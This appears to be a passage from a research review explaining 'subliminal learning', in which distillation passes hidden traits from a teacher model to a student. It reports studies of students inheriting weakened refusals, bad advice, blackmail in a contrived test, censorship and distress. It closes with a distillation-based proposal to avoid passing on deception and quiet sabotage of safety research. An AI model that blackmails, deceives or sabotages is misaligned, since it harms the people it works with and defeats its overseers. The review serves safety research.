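Let D be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. Let J be the Jacobian of the copied outputs, the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. If D is small, the teacher's copied outputs differ from the student's by about JD.

The student minimises half the squared difference. The gradient of that loss at the starting weights is −JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a learning rate of ε

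student's step = ε × JᵀJD

The dot product of this step with D tells us whether the student moves towards the teacher:

D · (ε × JᵀJD) = ε × |JD|²

A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step cannot take the student further from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The product is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's training left the copied outputs unchanged. If the teacher got its weights from one small gradient step on the digit loss, D is the direction that lowers that loss fastest, so the student's step also lowers the digit loss, even though the student trains on no digits.

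Some of the student's weights can still move the wrong way. Suppose a network has two weights, which the teacher's training raised by 1 and 2, and the copied output is the first weight minus the second. Then J is (1, −1), JD is −1 and JᵀJD is (−1, 1). The product with D is −1 + 2 = 1, so the student approaches the teacher overall. But its first weight moves away from the teacher's, so a trait that depended only on that weight would become weaker.

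Real training also takes thousands of steps. J changes as the student's weights change, and the teacher's total change D may no longer point in the direction that lowers the digit loss. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to digits, and the two networks may be too far apart for the approximation to hold.

### Many steps instead of one

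To test whether the one-step argument holds throughout training, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient the student followed to match the extra outputs with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were positively aligned on 78% of the steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, or an angle of 89.6 degrees.

The researchers removed that slight agreement by taking out the part of each update that would have lowered the digit loss. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before, so the distillation loss could not be used to tell whether the student was learning digits. This intervention requires labelled digits, so it can only block a trait that someone already knows how to measure. A proposed general defence, which keeps the student's outputs close to the starting model's early in training,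 lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

Li and colleagues explain the build-up with a kernel, a matrix of how much a training step on one input and output changes another output on another input. They split the effect of each student step into three parts. One has the same form as JᵀJ, so it can't push against what the teacher learned. The other two come from drift in the Jacobian and interference between training images, and the explanation assumes that these average out like noise. The measurements fit this account, but because it relies on that assumption, it doesn't guarantee the result over many steps. The kernel also helps explain why accuracy rose steeply between one and ten extra outputs, since a few outputs respond to only a few directions of change in the hidden layer.

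The identical start is not strictly necessary, though. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random hidden layers but kept the same output weights, which turn the last hidden layer into outputs. With enough extra outputs, the student still learned to recognize digits, even when it was a different type of network. Giving the digit outputs new random weights always reduced the student to guessing.

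Their explanation is that each extra output is a fixed random mixture of the last hidden layer's values. A student that matches enough mixtures on enough inputs must reproduce those values, which the existing digit weights can then use. This may also be why different starting weights failed completely in the other study, since a different start normally changes the output weights too.

### A fondness for cats, carried by numbers

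Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) telling it to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest without the prompt. The student often came to prefer the same animal. When Li and colleagues repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student named cats as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student whose teacher had no such prompt.

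In this version, the teacher and the student start with the same weights and differ only in the prompt, so D is zero and the derivation doesn't directly apply. Blank and colleagues propose that the prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the residual stream, and that the student learns to add a similar one. They calculated the vector as the average change the prompt makes to the stream. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and adding it without any prompt caused transfer. Undoing the student's change along the direction it had learned removed more than half of its new preference.

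The steering-vector account also predicts which preferences will transfer. For four of the 16 animals Blank and colleagues tried, adding the vector never produced the preference, and the student didn't learn it from the numbers either. But they acknowledge that steering vectors do not explain the digit experiment, so there may be more than one mechanism.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. They found transfer only at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but 12.9% without a system prompt.

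The claim about LoRA has not held up. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, used up to a million examples, and found transfer at every rank and when training all the weights. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also found transfer when training all the weights. The finding about context is separate, and is a good reason to test a student under several system prompts.

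In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named the cat for the first thousand steps, then suddenly began to do so. The probability it gave to "cat" had been rising smoothly, but the sampling method excluded unlikely tokens. A test based only on a student's sampled answers can therefore miss a trait that is already measurable in its logits.

A data set can contain a trait that a student trained on it does not learn. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that would make a set of number lists most predictable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the teacher's preferred animal. The method also recovered the animal from some data sets that had not changed the student's preferences, and the student did acquire the preference when its training method was changed.

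### More than animals

Copying the teacher's full probabilities, as ordinary distillation does, can transfer more than training on the teacher's text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned a numerical task, and the student trained on continuations of unrelated word lists. The student partly learned the task when it copied the teacher's probabilities, but did not learn it at all when it trained only on the tokens the teacher had chosen.

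Harmful behaviour can transfer too. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened teacher models' refusal of harmful requests. Students trained on those teachers' harmless answers inherited up to 61% of the change.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give bad advice, then used them to train students that started from the same original model. Students inherited the misalignment even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored each token. For a given teacher, the training text affected how much misalignment the student inherited, while the teacher determined which subjects and tasks it was strongest on. Training with an aligned teacher could reverse the misalignment.

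### Teachers from other model families

If a student could inherit hidden traits only from a teacher with the same starting point, a developer could prevent this by choosing a teacher from another model family. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared starting point is necessary, using small models and number lists. They counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did. "Points" are percentage points of probability.

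| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares were clearly above chance, so the teacher and student do not need a shared starting point, but without one the effect was usually small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general ability.

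Some of the signal may also be visible in the training data. In Pythia, lists of random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's produced 40 to 92% of the transfer. When students copied the teacher's probabilities instead, they received a probability for "bear" at each position, even in text that mentioned no animals. In one test between Pythia models of different sizes, leaving animal names out of the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer.

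Ordinary answers can carry traits between models more strongly than number lists do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda studied more troubling traits of Gemini models: expressing distress when repeatedly told they are wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

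Researchers trained the same base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. The student doubted the date and blackmailed when it was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It largely did neither when it was trained on the answers that the developers of Olmo, another model, had used in their own training. How much distress the student showed depended much less on which model had written the answers.

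Deleting suspicious examples had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date, the student's answers still expressed doubt about the date. When they kept those prompts but used the Olmo answers, the doubt disappeared. The results were the same for blackmail when they removed the 540 prompts that led to role-play or replaced the answers to them. After a deletion, the student's behaviour in such cases still depends on what it learns from the teacher's other answers, whereas a replacement trains it on a different behaviour.

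A replication in July 2026 used open models from different developers, and added political censorship to the list. The results varied by trait:

- **Distress:** A Qwen student of Google's Gemma 3 expressed more distress than one taught by Llama, even after a filter had removed every answer with detectable negative emotion. The effect was mild, at 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10. A stricter filter removed about twice as many answers but only lowered the score to 0.63.
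- **Blackmail:** Gemma 4 blackmailed in nearly every test. Its Qwen student almost never did, and neither did a small Llama student, which was probably not capable enough to follow the scenario. In a larger Nemotron student, the rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting role-play prompts left it at 26%, while replacing their answers reduced it to 9%.
- **Censorship:** A Llama student of Qwen denied about 35% of documented facts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects, compared with 1% before training. A filter had found only 4 answers on such subjects among 20,000. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers reduced the denials to about 5%.

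It is not clear why these traits get through. Google DeepMind's post lists seven possible explanations. For example, some answers may show the trait too mildly for a filter to notice, or the answers together may suggest a certain character, which the student then adopts in full. The researchers' teacher and student started from different weights, which they count as evidence against subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, but transfer between different models in their number experiments was usually much smaller. Ordinary answers also contain far more meaning than lists of numbers, so generalisation from that meaning seems more likely than subliminal learning.

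### Could distillation remove misalignment?

In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers using distillation to avoid passing on a model's unwanted tendencies. Suppose developers have a powerful model that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims they did not intend. They could take a weaker model they trust and train it to imitate the powerful one, using only examples they have chosen.

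The main hope is that developers have more control over the data when they train the student than they did with the original model. To make the original model capable, they may have needed training tasks on which it learned to cheat. Once it has the abilities, they can have it demonstrate them on other tasks and discard any demonstration in which it still cheats. If cheating had made the original model deceptive more generally, the student might not become deceptive. When the abilities came from reinforcement learning (training by reward), distilling them back into the original base model takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did.

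Greenblatt gives several reasons it might fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to catch, such as quiet sabotage of safety research. Even harmless examples may reveal so much about the teacher that training on them rebuilds similar internal workings in the student, with the same safety problems. And if training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce a deceptive one, the student will become deceptive too.

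Subliminal learning makes the second of these worries more concrete. If the student is the original base model, it starts from the same weights as the teacher did, and hidden transfer has been strongest in that case. Using a student from another model family would reduce the risk but not remove it, as the blackmail and censorship results show. Replacing the teacher's answers worked better than deleting them, but replacement requires another model that can do the task, and there may be none for the most advanced abilities.

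To detect subtle sabotage, Greenblatt suggests questioning the student during training, because at some point it may understand that an example is harmful but not yet be deceptive enough to hide this.

The proposal excludes students that train to match the teacher's activations or start from its pruned internals, because they would lose many of the safety advantages of distillation. A student made by pruning its teacher could keep an unwanted tendency in its weights no matter how carefully its developers chose the training text, much as Lee and colleagues' student kept its hidden ability in Korean.
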